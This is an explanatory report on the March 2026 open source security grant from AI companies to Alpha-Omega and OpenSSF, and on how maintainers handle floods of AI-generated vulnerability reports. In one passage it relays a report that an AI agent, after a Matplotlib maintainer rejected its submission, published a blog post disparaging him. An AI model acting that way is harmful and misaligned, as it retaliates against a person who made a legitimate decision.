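# How Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF planned to spend the March 2026 grant of $12.5 million for open source security

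## The grant, the two bodies that manage it, and how a vulnerability report is handled

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes and many other open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for the security of open source software. Seven donors pledged the money: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two security initiatives within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money.

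Open source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Companies build it into most of what they sell, but the maintainers who review changes, fix problems and publish releases often work unpaid. Maintainers also answer vulnerability reports, which are messages, usually private, telling a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could use. AI tools had made these reports much easier to produce. According to the Linux Foundation, maintainers faced an unprecedented influx of findings, many from automated systems, and lacked the people and tools to deal with them.

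Some of those findings were good. In a blog post about the grant, AWS cited Anthropic's statement a month earlier that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source projects. Other findings were "AI slop", meaning AI-generated reports or code that are wrong or of very low quality. AWS wrote that some projects had stopped accepting any outside contributions to keep the slop out. The same few people receive both sound reports and slop, and they have to read each report to tell which it is.

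The seven names belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. Only AWS stated its share in the announcement, $2.5 million. That is exactly a fifth of the total, so it is reasonable to guess, though not certain, that the five groups gave equal amounts. Several donors also build the models that find the vulnerabilities. AWS acknowledged this in the announcement, where its head of open source strategy argued that the models creating the problem could also help solve it.

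### Alpha-Omega

Alpha-Omega is a fund that gives security grants. Michael Winser, its co-founder, described its origins in 2026 on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*. Around the time OpenSSF began, in 2020, Microsoft and Google each paid money into a Linux Foundation account before deciding how to spend it. Winser then joined Google's open source security team and began talking to Michael Scovetta of Microsoft, who had written a paper called "Alpha-Omega" about how to reduce security risk.

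OpenSSF announced Alpha-Omega in February 2022, soon after a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, had sent companies rushing to update their software. The announcement put the first investment from Microsoft and Google at $5 million. "Alpha" would give the most critical projects tailored help, such as code audits and support with fixes. "Omega" would automatically scan at least 10,000 widely used projects, and its own analysts would sort the results before reporting serious flaws to the projects concerned. In the 2026 surge of reports, maintainers do most of that sorting themselves.

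Alpha-Omega is legally a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation. Judging by the foundation's agreement for another such fund, *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a directed fund raises, budgets and spends money for a stated purpose under its own charter and governing board. Microsoft and Google committed another $5 million to Alpha-Omega in May 2023. OpenSSF reported that Alpha-Omega made ten grants to eight organisations that year, worth over $2.8 million in total, or about $350,000 per organisation. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million. The new $12.5 million, which it shares with OpenSSF, is more than half of all it had granted in four years.

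Winser said on the podcast that Alpha-Omega had no full-time staff and that he himself worked part-time, in retirement. Its website lists a leadership team of seven, five of whom work for Google, Microsoft or AWS, all donors to the fund, along with two Linux Foundation employees who look after operations and marketing. Because it has so few people, Alpha-Omega mostly pays other organisations to do security work and does not manage that work closely. Grantees send in monthly reports, which Alpha-Omega publishes. Winser conceded that it judges its own impact from anecdotes, which he thought good enough at its present size.

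### OpenSSF, and how the two are connected

OpenSSF is a membership body that launched in August 2020. It brought together the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation had started after the Heartbleed bug of 2014, and a coalition that GitHub's security researchers had founded. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 117 member organisations. Premier members pay $250,000 or more, companies with fewer than 100 employees pay $5,000, and qualifying nonprofits pay nothing.

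OpenSSF's Governing Board controls the budget, and its Technical Advisory Council sets the technical strategy. Its working groups, of which there were ten in 2025, produce guides, standards, software and training on subjects such as vulnerability disclosure and the security of package registries (services such as npm and PyPI, where developers download open source components). OpenSSF says anyone may take part in a working group, including non-members.

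The council also gives out money, but much less than Alpha-Omega. It awarded $663,248 to 14 initiatives in 2025, an average of about $47,000, after funding five proposals with $100,000 the year before. The money usually pays for audits, technical writers and interns. Only OpenSSF's own technical initiatives can apply (OpenSSF, *Technical Initiative Funding*), so the maintainer of an unrelated library who is overwhelmed by vulnerability reports cannot get help this way. When OpenSSF (2024) set up the process, it promised that if it could not afford a request, it would pass it to other funders, such as Alpha-Omega.

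Sources differ on whether Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF are separate organisations. Alpha-Omega's *Reports* page describes the fund as "an OpenSSF project" in 2022 and as working "in partnership with OpenSSF" in 2023. AWS wrote in March 2026 that Alpha-Omega sits inside OpenSSF, while Google, in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, called it the Linux Foundation's project. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega* page calls it "an associated project", but nobody seems to have settled what that means. In an undated overview of its structure, OpenSSF listed its governance relationship with Alpha-Omega among the things it had yet to define, and the council's list of initiatives gives Alpha-Omega's status as "TBD". Bob Callaway of Google and Michael Scovetta of Microsoft sit on both the council and Alpha-Omega's leadership team.

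Alpha-Omega appears to have its own money and decision-makers, while sharing a parent organization and some people with OpenSSF. This matters mainly for the accounts, because OpenSSF's headline figures for 2025 include $5.8 million that Alpha-Omega invested in 14 projects. OpenSSF (2026) repeated that sum among its collective results when it announced its part in the new grant. Adding the two bodies' published totals therefore counts the same dollars twice. The figures also differ, since Alpha-Omega put its 2025 spending at over $7 million in *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, but the two bodies may be counting different things.

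### What happens to a vulnerability report

By convention, someone who finds a flaw in an open source project tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a fix, and the flaw is made public when users can protect themselves. This is called "coordinated disclosure". GitHub, the site where many open source projects keep their code, has a private inbox for these reports, which maintainers must switch on. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* warns that maintainers are not notified of new reports by default, so a report can sit unseen.

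Alpha-Omega funds security engineer Ulises Gascon's work on the JavaScript platform Node.js. His *Handling Your First GHSA* (GitHub Security Advisory), which Alpha-Omega published in late 2026, describes what maintainers face when a vulnerability report arrives. In most projects, he wrote, one person receives the report, and nobody has checked it beforehand. The sender may be a professional researcher or a beginner using a chatbot. Some senders hope for a bug bounty, a payment that some companies and projects offer for valid vulnerability reports. Others, Winser said on the podcast, want recognition or just want to do something cool.

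The first step is **triage**, in which the maintainer decides whether the report is valid, new, in scope and urgent before anyone writes a fix. GitHub's reporting system lets the maintainer accept the report as a private draft advisory, ask the sender for more detail, or close it, preferably with a reason. According to Gascon, around 95% of reports to Lodash, a popular JavaScript library, are closed, and many of the rejected reports came with demonstration code that ran.

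Working code is not enough because the dispute is often about scope. For example, a library may rely on the program that calls it to check input first. Someone who feeds the library hostile input directly will get an alarming result but will show the maintainers nothing new. A maintainer can settle such a case by pointing to a sentence in the project's threat model, a written statement of what the project is meant to protect, against whom, and what is out of scope. Winser complained that people who search for flaws with AI tools usually have no published threat model to work from.

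Then somebody must **reproduce** the problem: set up the affected version, follow the sender's steps and see whether an attacker could gain anything. OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, who hosts the podcast, said developers had told him that a rigorous check takes two to eight hours per report, whether the report is confirmed or rejected. Combined with the Lodash figure, that means 20 reports would take 40 to 160 hours and yield one vulnerability to fix. The two numbers come from different people, and an experienced maintainer can surely close an obviously invalid report in minutes, so the real total is probably lower. Still, most of that time would go on reports that lead to no fix. Maintainers wanted help with this work before the present surge. In *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024), they listed assistance with analysis and triage more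 often than any other improvement.

Even good reports can add to maintainers' work. Winser described an experienced researcher who used AI to look for flaws, weeded out the low-quality results and sent the rest to a project. The maintainers agreed that the flaws were real but saw no realistic way for an attacker to use them to gain privileges. They still did not want to throw the reports away, so they had more work than before.

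**Remediation** means writing, testing and releasing a fix. It begins once the maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability. They work in a temporary private copy of the code because attackers watch public changes for hints. Gascon found that the code change is usually small. Testing it is more awkward because GitHub does not run a project's automated checks in the private copy. Maintainers must look for the errors those checks would catch by hand, on whatever systems they can set up themselves.

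Next the maintainers may request a **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, which gives the flaw a unique number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Security teams and scanning tools all use this number to identify the flaw. GitHub lets maintainers request a CVE from the draft advisory and says that assignment takes one to three days. If the flaw is urgent, GitHub advises them to publish the advisory first and get the number afterwards.

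The last step is the **coordinated release**. The maintainers merge the fix, publish a new version and make the advisory public, with the affected versions and instructions for updating. GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, then warns developers whose software uses the library. GitHub squashes each fix into a single change with a generic title, which projects that generate their release notes automatically may have to rewrite by hand. On publication, it also deletes the private copy and the discussion in it. According to GitHub, most security professionals aim to deal with a confirmed vulnerability within 90 days. Under its policy for flaws it reports to others, OpenSSF waits at most 90 days before going public.

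A project that gets two such reports a year can absorb all this, but many now get far more. Gascon wrote that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects and assigns CVEs for them, went from three CVEs in 2025 to almost 150 by late 2026. For all software, open source or not, he cited a count of 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October 2026, up 125% on the same date a year earlier. *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation*, Mirko Swillus's account of a United Nations open source meeting he attended for Alpha-Omega in 2026, identified manual triage, verification and patching as the bottleneck. CVE counts capture only part of that work, since a report that a maintainer reads, tests and rejects normally gets no CVE.

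## What the March 2026 statements promised and left open

The Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF, AWS, Google and GitHub each published their own explanation of the grant on 17 March. *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* was GitHub's. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed quotations to the Linux Foundation's press release. Alpha-Omega's post gives the most detail but is only about a page long. The promises fall roughly into three groups: tools for handling vulnerability reports, support for maintainers, and long-term security work.

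| Statement | Tools for reports and fixes | Support for maintainers | Long-term security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Security tools that fit projects' existing workflows | Direct work with maintainers and their communities | "Sustainable" solutions and preventative measures |
| Alpha-Omega | AI that finds and fixes flaws with few false positives | Workshops, talks and free guidance, to reach 100,000 maintainers | Advanced AI security for 10,000 critical projects |
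| OpenSSF | Help with triage of AI-generated reports | Strategies tailored to maintainers' needs | Stronger security practices across projects |
| AWS | Automation to confirm real flaws and filter out poor reports | Training | Fixes made in a way that keeps projects healthy |
| Google | Tools that turn AI findings into fixes | Advanced tools put directly in maintainers' hands | General investment in stability and security |
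| GitHub | AI security built into existing workflows | Easier access to AI security tools | Stronger security for critical projects |

### How specific the promises were

OpenSSF came closest to answering the maintainers' complaint, writing that the money would help them with "the triage and processing" of the AI-generated reports they were already receiving. AWS was slightly more concrete about what such help would do, but neither organisation named a tool, said who would build it, or explained how a filter would recognise a bad report. This is hard because many of the reports that Lodash rejects come with demonstration code that runs.

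Alpha-Omega's first objective, by contrast, was for critical projects to use AI on their own code to find and quickly fix exploitable flaws. It wanted the tools to produce little slop and add little to maintainers' work. A project that scans its own code can fix flaws before strangers report them, which should eventually shorten the queue, though a maintainer with 20 unread reports might reasonably object that a new scanner will add more. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF may have meant to divide the work, with one looking for flaws and the other handling incoming reports, but neither said so.

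Alpha-Omega also wanted at least 100,000 maintainers to know about AI security tools and use them effectively. A newsletter might be enough to make maintainers aware of a tool, but teaching them to use it well is much harder, and so is counting how many have learned. For comparison, OpenSSF counted nearly 20,000 enrolments in its free courses in 2025, and presumably many of those students were not open source maintainers.

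Nobody promised to pay maintainers for the hours they spend on reports. AWS wrote that the work of patching "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers", but did not say who else would do it. Winser hinted at an answer in the press release. He said Alpha-Omega had shown it could improve security by funding audits and placing security experts in open source organisations, and would now scale up that expertise. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* website, a programme of resident security engineers started in May 2026.

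The long-term promises were the vaguest. Steve Fernandez, OpenSSF's general manager, spoke of giving maintainers tools and standards to prevent problems. Alpha-Omega gave the only number: it wanted 10,000 critical projects to have advanced AI security tools before the same capabilities became widely available to attackers. 10,000 was also its target for automatic scans in 2022.

That deadline has no date, and by the account of one donor, AWS, it had already passed. AWS wrote on the same day that potential attackers had "equal access to powerful AI models". Alpha-Omega was presumably thinking of models more advanced than those on sale in March. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release it to the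 public, but gave access to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some of those organisations look after many projects, but the total was still far short of 10,000.

Alpha-Omega wrote that it would judge success by whether maintainers could use AI to reduce risk, fix serious vulnerabilities faster and strengthen the software supply chain, not by how much AI it introduced. OpenSSF said the same in almost identical words. This is a sensible test, especially for a fund whose donors sell AI, but only speed is easy to measure, and that requires a record of how long fixes took before the grant. OpenSSF reported that its focused security work led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities in 2025, but neither organization published a typical time from report to fix alongside its promises.

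### Who gave the money and who received it

The Linux Foundation listed seven donors, but AWS, Google and GitHub each counted five. All three treated Google and Google DeepMind as one donor. AWS named Microsoft but not GitHub, GitHub named itself but not Microsoft, and Google wrote "Microsoft/GitHub". The companies therefore seem to have thought of the grant as five contributions, which strengthens the guess that each gave $2.5 million, the amount AWS stated. Google and GitHub did not give their shares in their posts.

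Anthropic may have revealed its share indirectly. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, it wrote that it had "donated $2.5M to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation". The amount matches an equal share of the March grant, and the recipients and route are the same. But Anthropic did not mention that grant. Neither did *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), by the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, which presented the donation as part of the new project. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) again attributed the company's direct donations to Project Glasswing.

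Either Anthropic announced the same $2.5 million twice, or it gave a second sum within a month of the first. The first explanation seems more likely, though nobody has confirmed it in these announcements. Adding the April donation to the $12.5 million could therefore count the same money twice.

It is even less clear how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF divide the grant. AWS wrote in its blog post that both would receive funding, but in the press release its head of open source strategy described the company's $2.5 million as an investment "in Alpha-Omega". GitHub wrote that the entire $12.5 million would support Alpha-Omega and did not mention OpenSSF. AWS also described Anthropic and OpenAI as new members of Alpha-Omega. This suggests that Alpha-Omega controls most of the money. But OpenSSF clearly expected some of it, since it wrote that the funding would help it provide "active resources and dedicated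 projects".

The six published statements do not specify how Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would divide the money, and they include no budget or timetable. They repeatedly refer to "critical" projects but give no other criteria for choosing which projects to help. Google said the donors were "pledging" the money but did not say when they would pay it.

Alpha-Omega said it disbursed about $7 million in 2025. Over $3.5 million of that paid for security engineers at major open source foundations, $1.75 million went to package registries and $1.25 million went to audits. If Alpha-Omega received the whole $12.5 million and spent it in the same proportions, about $6.3 million would go to engineers, $3.1 million to registries and $2.2 million to audits. But it presented the new money as a response to changed conditions, so the proportions may well change.

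Alpha-Omega set some rules for applicants later, when it replaced rolling applications with a quarterly cycle. It acknowledged that the old system had often made waits unpredictable and distributed money unevenly. According to Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply*, projects now submit a short form in the first month of a quarter. Those that fit the fund's aims spend the second month writing a proposal with a member of its team, and the fund makes decisions and payments in the third.

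Applicants must use a recognised open source licence and explain why their software is critical. Alpha-Omega then considers how much the money would improve security and how well it and the applicant worked together on the proposal. A grant may pay for a full-time maintainer or outside auditors, for example. The agreements set few deadlines, but Alpha-Omega warns grantees that future funding depends on meaningful progress.

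These rules apply to Alpha-Omega's grants in general, and Alpha-Omega did not connect them to the March money. It also has other backers, including the bank Citi, so a grant it makes after March 2026 may not include any of the $12.5 million. The same is true of the seed funding that the Linux Foundation said Alpha-Omega would provide for Akrites, a scheme for coordinating fixes to critical open source software. Akrites was one of at least five such efforts that companies and foundations announced within about two months, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026).

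### Other money announced around the same time

In the same blog post as the March grant, GitHub announced a separate $5.5 million for its own Secure Open Source Fund. This commitment consists of funding and credits for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The fund combines money with security training and had supported 138 projects by March. Each project in the round starting in late April was to receive $10,000, three weeks of training and $100,000 in Azure credits.

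At those rates, $5.5 million would cover exactly 50 projects, with $500,000 in cash and the rest in credits. That may be a coincidence, since GitHub did not publish a breakdown. But maintainers could learn from the post what a successful applicant would get and when, which none of the statements about the $12.5 million made clear.

GitHub also promised to improve its private reporting system to reduce the burden of low-quality reports. This was more specific than any promise about triage under the March grant, because GitHub named the product it would change. Any benefit to maintainers from that change will come from GitHub's own development work.

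Anthropic's April announcement included another $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open source projects. The foundation said the money would help pay for its infrastructure, including build systems and security processes. Anthropic's other support was mostly credits for using its models, with up to $100 million for Mythos Preview in April and $35 million for a new open source security fund in August. Credits can pay for scans, but they can't pay volunteers for the time they spend reading the results.

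In October Anthropic (2026) also began offering open source projects regular free scans. If Alpha-Omega reports that 10,000 projects have advanced AI security tools, some of them will probably have got those tools from programmes like this one, so Alpha-Omega would need to say which projects the March money helped.

### How far $12.5 million goes

The $12.5 million is a lot of money for Alpha-Omega. By OpenSSF's count, Alpha-Omega made $5.8 million in grants in 2025, so the new money would last about 2.2 years at that rate, or about 1.8 years using Alpha-Omega's own higher figure for its spending. The 2025 grants went to 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each. The new money would support about 30 projects at that average, or about 36 at the 2023 average of just over $350,000 (Alpha-Omega, 2024).

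But Winser spoke in the press release of bringing AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". The next table divides the whole grant equally among different numbers of recipients and shows how much work each share would buy at an assumed rate of $60 an hour, excluding all overheads.

| Recipients | Share of $12.5 million | Work at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about $417,000 | about 6,900 hours |
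| 500 | $25,000 | about 420 hours |
| 10,000 | $1,250 | about 21 hours |
| 100,000 | $125 | about 2 hours |

A project with $25,000 could hire someone full-time for around ten weeks, which might be enough to clear a backlog. If the grant were split equally among 100,000 projects, the low end of Winser's range, each would get $125. That could pay someone to check one easy report, as Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours. With 200,000 projects, the share would fall to $62.50.

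Winser therefore cannot have meant cash for each project, and his promise makes sense only for things that cost about the same however many people use them. A guide to triage takes as long to write for 100 readers as for 100,000. If GitHub improves the form through which people submit reports, every project that uses the form benefits. Similarly, a security improvement to a package registry can protect all the projects that publish there. An audit reaches far fewer people directly. Alpha-Omega's $1.25 million for just over 60 audits in 2025 works out at about $21,000 each, so the whole grant would buy about 600 at that price.

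Shared tools still have costs that grow with use, because every AI scan uses computing time and someone has to check what it finds. Alpha-Omega also promised to work directly with foundations and maintainers and fit the tools into their "unique development workflows". An engineer could do that properly for 30 projects, or perhaps for 500 with help from the foundations that host them. At $1,250 per project, Alpha-Omega would have to rely heavily on volunteers or donated computing. It acknowledged needing "mechanisms that can scale beyond one-off engagements", but did not describe any.

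In the press release announcing the grant, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem." He thought OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers with triage. OpenSSF softened the remark in its own post, writing that grant funding was "not the sole solution". Six days later, in IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026), a Linux maintainer discussed where open source developers could use help.

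### Should the donors get credit for this?

It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security to Fix a Problem* said in the rest of its headline that the companies had helped create the problem with their tools. It gave the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose bug bounty began receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports in 2025 that the senders had not checked or even understood. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, threatened to ban the senders and ridicule them publicly, but the reports kept coming. The project closed the bounty after receiving 20 submissions in the first few weeks of 2026. It's FOSS still called the grant a step in the right direction, but said that such rich companies needed to do better.

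AWS answered that the same models can help fix the flaws, but in March the evidence for this came largely from the companies themselves. Google, for example, said its tools Big Sleep and CodeMender had helped protect its own systems, including the Chrome browser. Google can pay engineers to review what those tools produce, whereas many open source projects have one or two volunteers.

Later reports partly support AWS. Zemlin wrote in April that Kroah-Hartman had been sceptical at first but now thought some AI-generated patches were "pretty good". Robinson told Poireault in September that the models had become much better at finding and fixing problems. He said maintainers were now receiving many genuine findings, whereas earlier they had mostly struggled with slop. He added that even Stenberg had changed his mind and begun to see the value of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

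Yet maintainers still had too much to do. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault's magazine that its security inbox used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now received roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Even when a model writes good patches, someone must still recognise duplicate reports, then test and release the fixes. By October, Anthropic conceded that Project Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk sufficiently.

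The donors' better argument is that the flaws were in the code before the models found them. Attackers can use AI too, so maintainers are safer if they look first. Christian Grobmeier, who maintains Log4j, made this point in a remark GitHub quoted: "our AI has to be better than the attacking AI." This is a good reason to give maintainers AI tools, but it doesn't establish how much the companies should pay towards the extra work, or whether $12.5 million is anywhere near enough.

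The companies also stand to gain if open source projects come to depend on their products. AWS used part of its post about the grant to describe its own AI services, and employees of the donors hold most of the seats on Alpha-Omega's leadership team. Alpha-Omega has decided not to count AI adoption as success, which should help keep it from buying tools for their own sake. But the March statements include no rule on whether it may spend the grant on the donors' own products.

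## What maintainers interviewed in March 2026 said they needed

Six days after the Linux Foundation announced the grant, IT Brew asked the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman where open source developers could use help. He pointed to the 500 most used open source projects, which usually have "one to five developers" and could use help with triaging fixes and assigning CVEs. He imagined the grant paying for bug-fixing tools that these projects could run locally. His kernel colleagues were receiving many AI-generated reports of real bugs, but he said the core Linux team could handle them.

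### Why a small team needs this help

Triage is hard on a small team because it can't wait and few people are able to do it. At curl, the data-transfer program, seven people share the job. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours each. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he said some of the others might have only three hours a week for it, so a single report could take all the time they had that week. On a project with two developers, both must share the reading and also judge any patches that strangers send, since a careless patch can break something else.

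Getting the number is the easy part of issuing a CVE. Maintainers also have to work out how serious the flaw is, when it entered the code and which versions contain it, and then write an advisory that users can act on. Stenberg listed most of these steps in *The pressure* (2026). Curl can assign its own CVE numbers, but many small projects have to ask GitHub or another organisation for them. Most of this work concerns flaws that nobody ever attacks. According to a count that IT Brew cited, the kernel had 5,803 CVEs in 2025, and attackers had exploited one. Maintainers can't save time by refusing to give a minor vulnerability a CVE, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and somebody else would assign one, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

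IT Brew did not report why Kroah-Hartman wanted tools that run locally. Cost is one likely reason, since a volunteer project would not have to pay a provider for every scan or depend on a donor's credits. Secrecy may be another. *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026) summarises, in French, a talk in August in which Kroah-Hartman argued that public chatbots pass one user's discovery on to others who ask similar questions. He thought this explained why the kernel team often received nearly identical reports at almost the same time. His explanation is doubtful, because two people who run the same model on the same code will often find the same bug anyway. Still, a maintainer may reasonably prefer not to send details of an unfixed vulnerability to an outside company's server.

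Stenberg already had good tools in March because, as he wrote in *Daniel's week* of 20 March 2026, his regular email to curl's followers, companies offer well-known projects services that would otherwise be too expensive for them. That week he had run an AI code analyser at its maximum setting, and it reported almost 100 issues. He guessed that 80–90% were accurate, though none was terrible. Less famous projects may lack such tools, and any that get them will also need someone to go through the reported issues.

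### Other interviews that month

A week before the grant, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported that some projects were getting hundreds of bug reports at a time, though most small projects were not yet affected. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Axios partly blamed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent that almost anyone could set up to search projects for bugs and report them. Robinson said many senders lacked the knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions, which leaves the maintainers to investigate alone.

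"We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this," said James Ranson, who maintains Trickster, a caching proxy. Axios did not quote him asking for any particular help. It wrote that the slop was mostly reaching the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with it. Rejecting a submission could also be unpleasant. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected one from an AI agent, which then reportedly published a blog post disparaging him.

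In late March, Robinson and Kroah-Hartman appeared together on theCUBE, a technology video channel, at the KubeCon conference in Amsterdam. Kroah-Hartman repeated that the kernel had enough people to share the work, while many far smaller projects did not. He expected the grant to get those projects the tools they needed.

Robinson said the programme was considering giving developers credits to use AI models and sending people to help them integrate the tools. It was also considering an AI adviser that might group similar patches and recommend the best ones to a maintainer. Credits usually pay for models on a provider's servers, so they might not meet Kroah-Hartman's wish for local tools. Help with integration might matter more to a project whose only developer has no time to set up the tools.

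### Relief from false reports

Maintainers who complain about too many reports may need fewer false reports, or more people to fix the flaws that true reports describe. A good filter helps with false reports, but someone still has to fix all the flaws that the true ones describe.

In 2025, curl needed a way to filter out bad vulnerability reports. Its bug bounty had started in 2019 and eventually paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that for years the team had confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities, but that the rate fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and senders who argued about how serious their finding was but would not help fix it.

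Most reports had always been wrong. About 65% of submissions in the bounty's first five and a half years were not even bugs, but Stenberg wrote at the time that the team could usually dismiss the rubbish within minutes. Long, well-argued reports that turned out to be false took longer to dismiss, and chatbots can produce reports like these in seconds.

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved from HackerOne, a platform for receiving such reports, to GitHub's private inbox, but returned to HackerOne a month later. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that a reporting system should let a small team block abusive senders, limit how often people submit, label slop and discuss a report without the sender reading along. He also wanted to publish every report once the team had dealt with it, including the invalid ones. GitHub's inbox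 fell short on several of these points. These modest requests would mostly help with bad reports.

It's unclear how much ending the bounty helped. In early February, LWN, a news site about Linux, reported Stenberg's first impression that it might not make much difference. Three weeks later he wrote that the flood had mostly stopped. By April he considered slop a solved problem at curl, but AI models had improved in the meantime, so ending the bounty may be only part of the reason. Curl was also unusual. According to figures Stenberg got from HackerOne, reports to comparable projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year.

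### Capacity to fix true ones

Kroah-Hartman told theCUBE that the kernel team had been getting obvious AI slop until "something switched a month ago", which would be around late February. He said he didn't know why, but the new reports were real, and maintainers of other core projects were seeing the same thing. Many of the bugs were small and easy to find, because the tools looked for other instances of mistakes that somebody had already fixed.

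Stenberg dated curl's change to March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that the team was again confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and that more of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs. He asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, Git, Python and Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers with nothing to complain about were probably less likely to answer. Still, the replies show that the change reached well beyond curl and the kernel.

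Better reports meant more work for curl, because the volume had also doubled. For every 100 reports in 2025, the team confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities. At a rate of 15.5%, 200 reports would include 31 vulnerabilities, more than six times as many, and 169 reports that were not vulnerabilities, up from about 95. The team therefore needed more help with triage and far more with remediation, since even a perfect filter would have left 31 vulnerabilities that each needed a patch and an advisory.

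The kernel team handled its own increase in security reports by recruiting extra maintainers. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer who created the load balancer HAProxy, described this in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted. The kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week during a period of slop. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, and most were now correct. The extra maintainers partly explain why Kroah-Hartman said in the same month that the kernel could cope, but a project with one developer usually has nobody to recruit.

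Kroah-Hartman also seemed to care more about getting patches than about getting fewer messages. Robinson worried that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers deal with vulnerabilities in their products, would lead 1,000 companies to send the kernel team slightly different patches for the same bug. "I would love to have that problem," Kroah-Hartman replied. In his August talk, he said the team was filtering AI reports by asking for a patch with each report. This excludes some careless senders and gives the maintainer a starting point for the fix.

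### Four real findings out of 30

One number from Kroah-Hartman seems to contradict his account of reports becoming real. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026*, an undated article about Robinson's appearance at KubeCon, reported that an advanced AI model had flagged 30 vulnerabilities and that only four were legitimate. Techzine did not name the model or say who ran it, and the count may predate the improvement that Kroah-Hartman noticed around late February.

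It's also unclear what the 30 items were. Techzine wrote that the other 26 were redundant, relied on outdated training data or introduced regressions, meaning they broke something that had worked. Only a code change can introduce a regression, so the batch must have included proposed fixes. Some of the redundant items may have described real bugs that somebody had already fixed. Robinson and Kroah-Hartman agreed on theCUBE that this happens, because a model learns from a snapshot of the code that soon goes out of date.

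The next table compares this count with others from the same two maintainers.

| Maintainer and period | What he counted | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Stenberg, 2019 to 2024 | 477 reports to curl's bounty | 15% vulnerabilities, 19% other bugs |
| Stenberg, 2025 | Reports to curl's bounty | Under 5% vulnerabilities |
| Stenberg, spring 2026 | Reports to curl without a bounty | 15–16% vulnerabilities, plus other bugs |
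| Stenberg, March 2026 | Almost 100 issues from his own AI scan | Perhaps 80–90% accurate |
| Kroah-Hartman, undated | 30 findings from one AI model | 13% legitimate |
| Kroah-Hartman, August 2026 | Findings from the best AI models | Two thirds to three quarters real |

Four in 30 is close to curl's rate in the spring, when Stenberg was praising the quality of the reports. A low rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was normal before AI too. The much higher figures probably count any real bug, whether or not an attacker could use it. Stenberg also chose the tool for his scan and, unlike most people who send reports to curl, knew the code. Even if the models are right three quarters of the time, someone has to identify the errors, and Kroah-Hartman said in August that this takes great skill with the code in question.

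### Who was speaking

These accounts come from a handful of people, several of whom have ties to the grant. Kroah-Hartman is a Linux Foundation fellow and supplied a quotation for its press release. Robinson works for OpenSSF, which helps manage the money, so he had a reason to describe problems that his programme could solve. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, runs KubeCon and sponsored the interview on theCUBE. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026) disclosed the sponsorship and stated that sponsors have no editorial control.

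Kroah-Hartman's account is more believable because he wasn't asking for help for his own team. But he has worked for years on one of the largest open source projects, and he was describing what much smaller ones needed. None of the interviewers seems to have asked a developer from his list of 500 what would help most. Ranson, who comes closest to being such a developer, is quoted only in a single sentence about dread.

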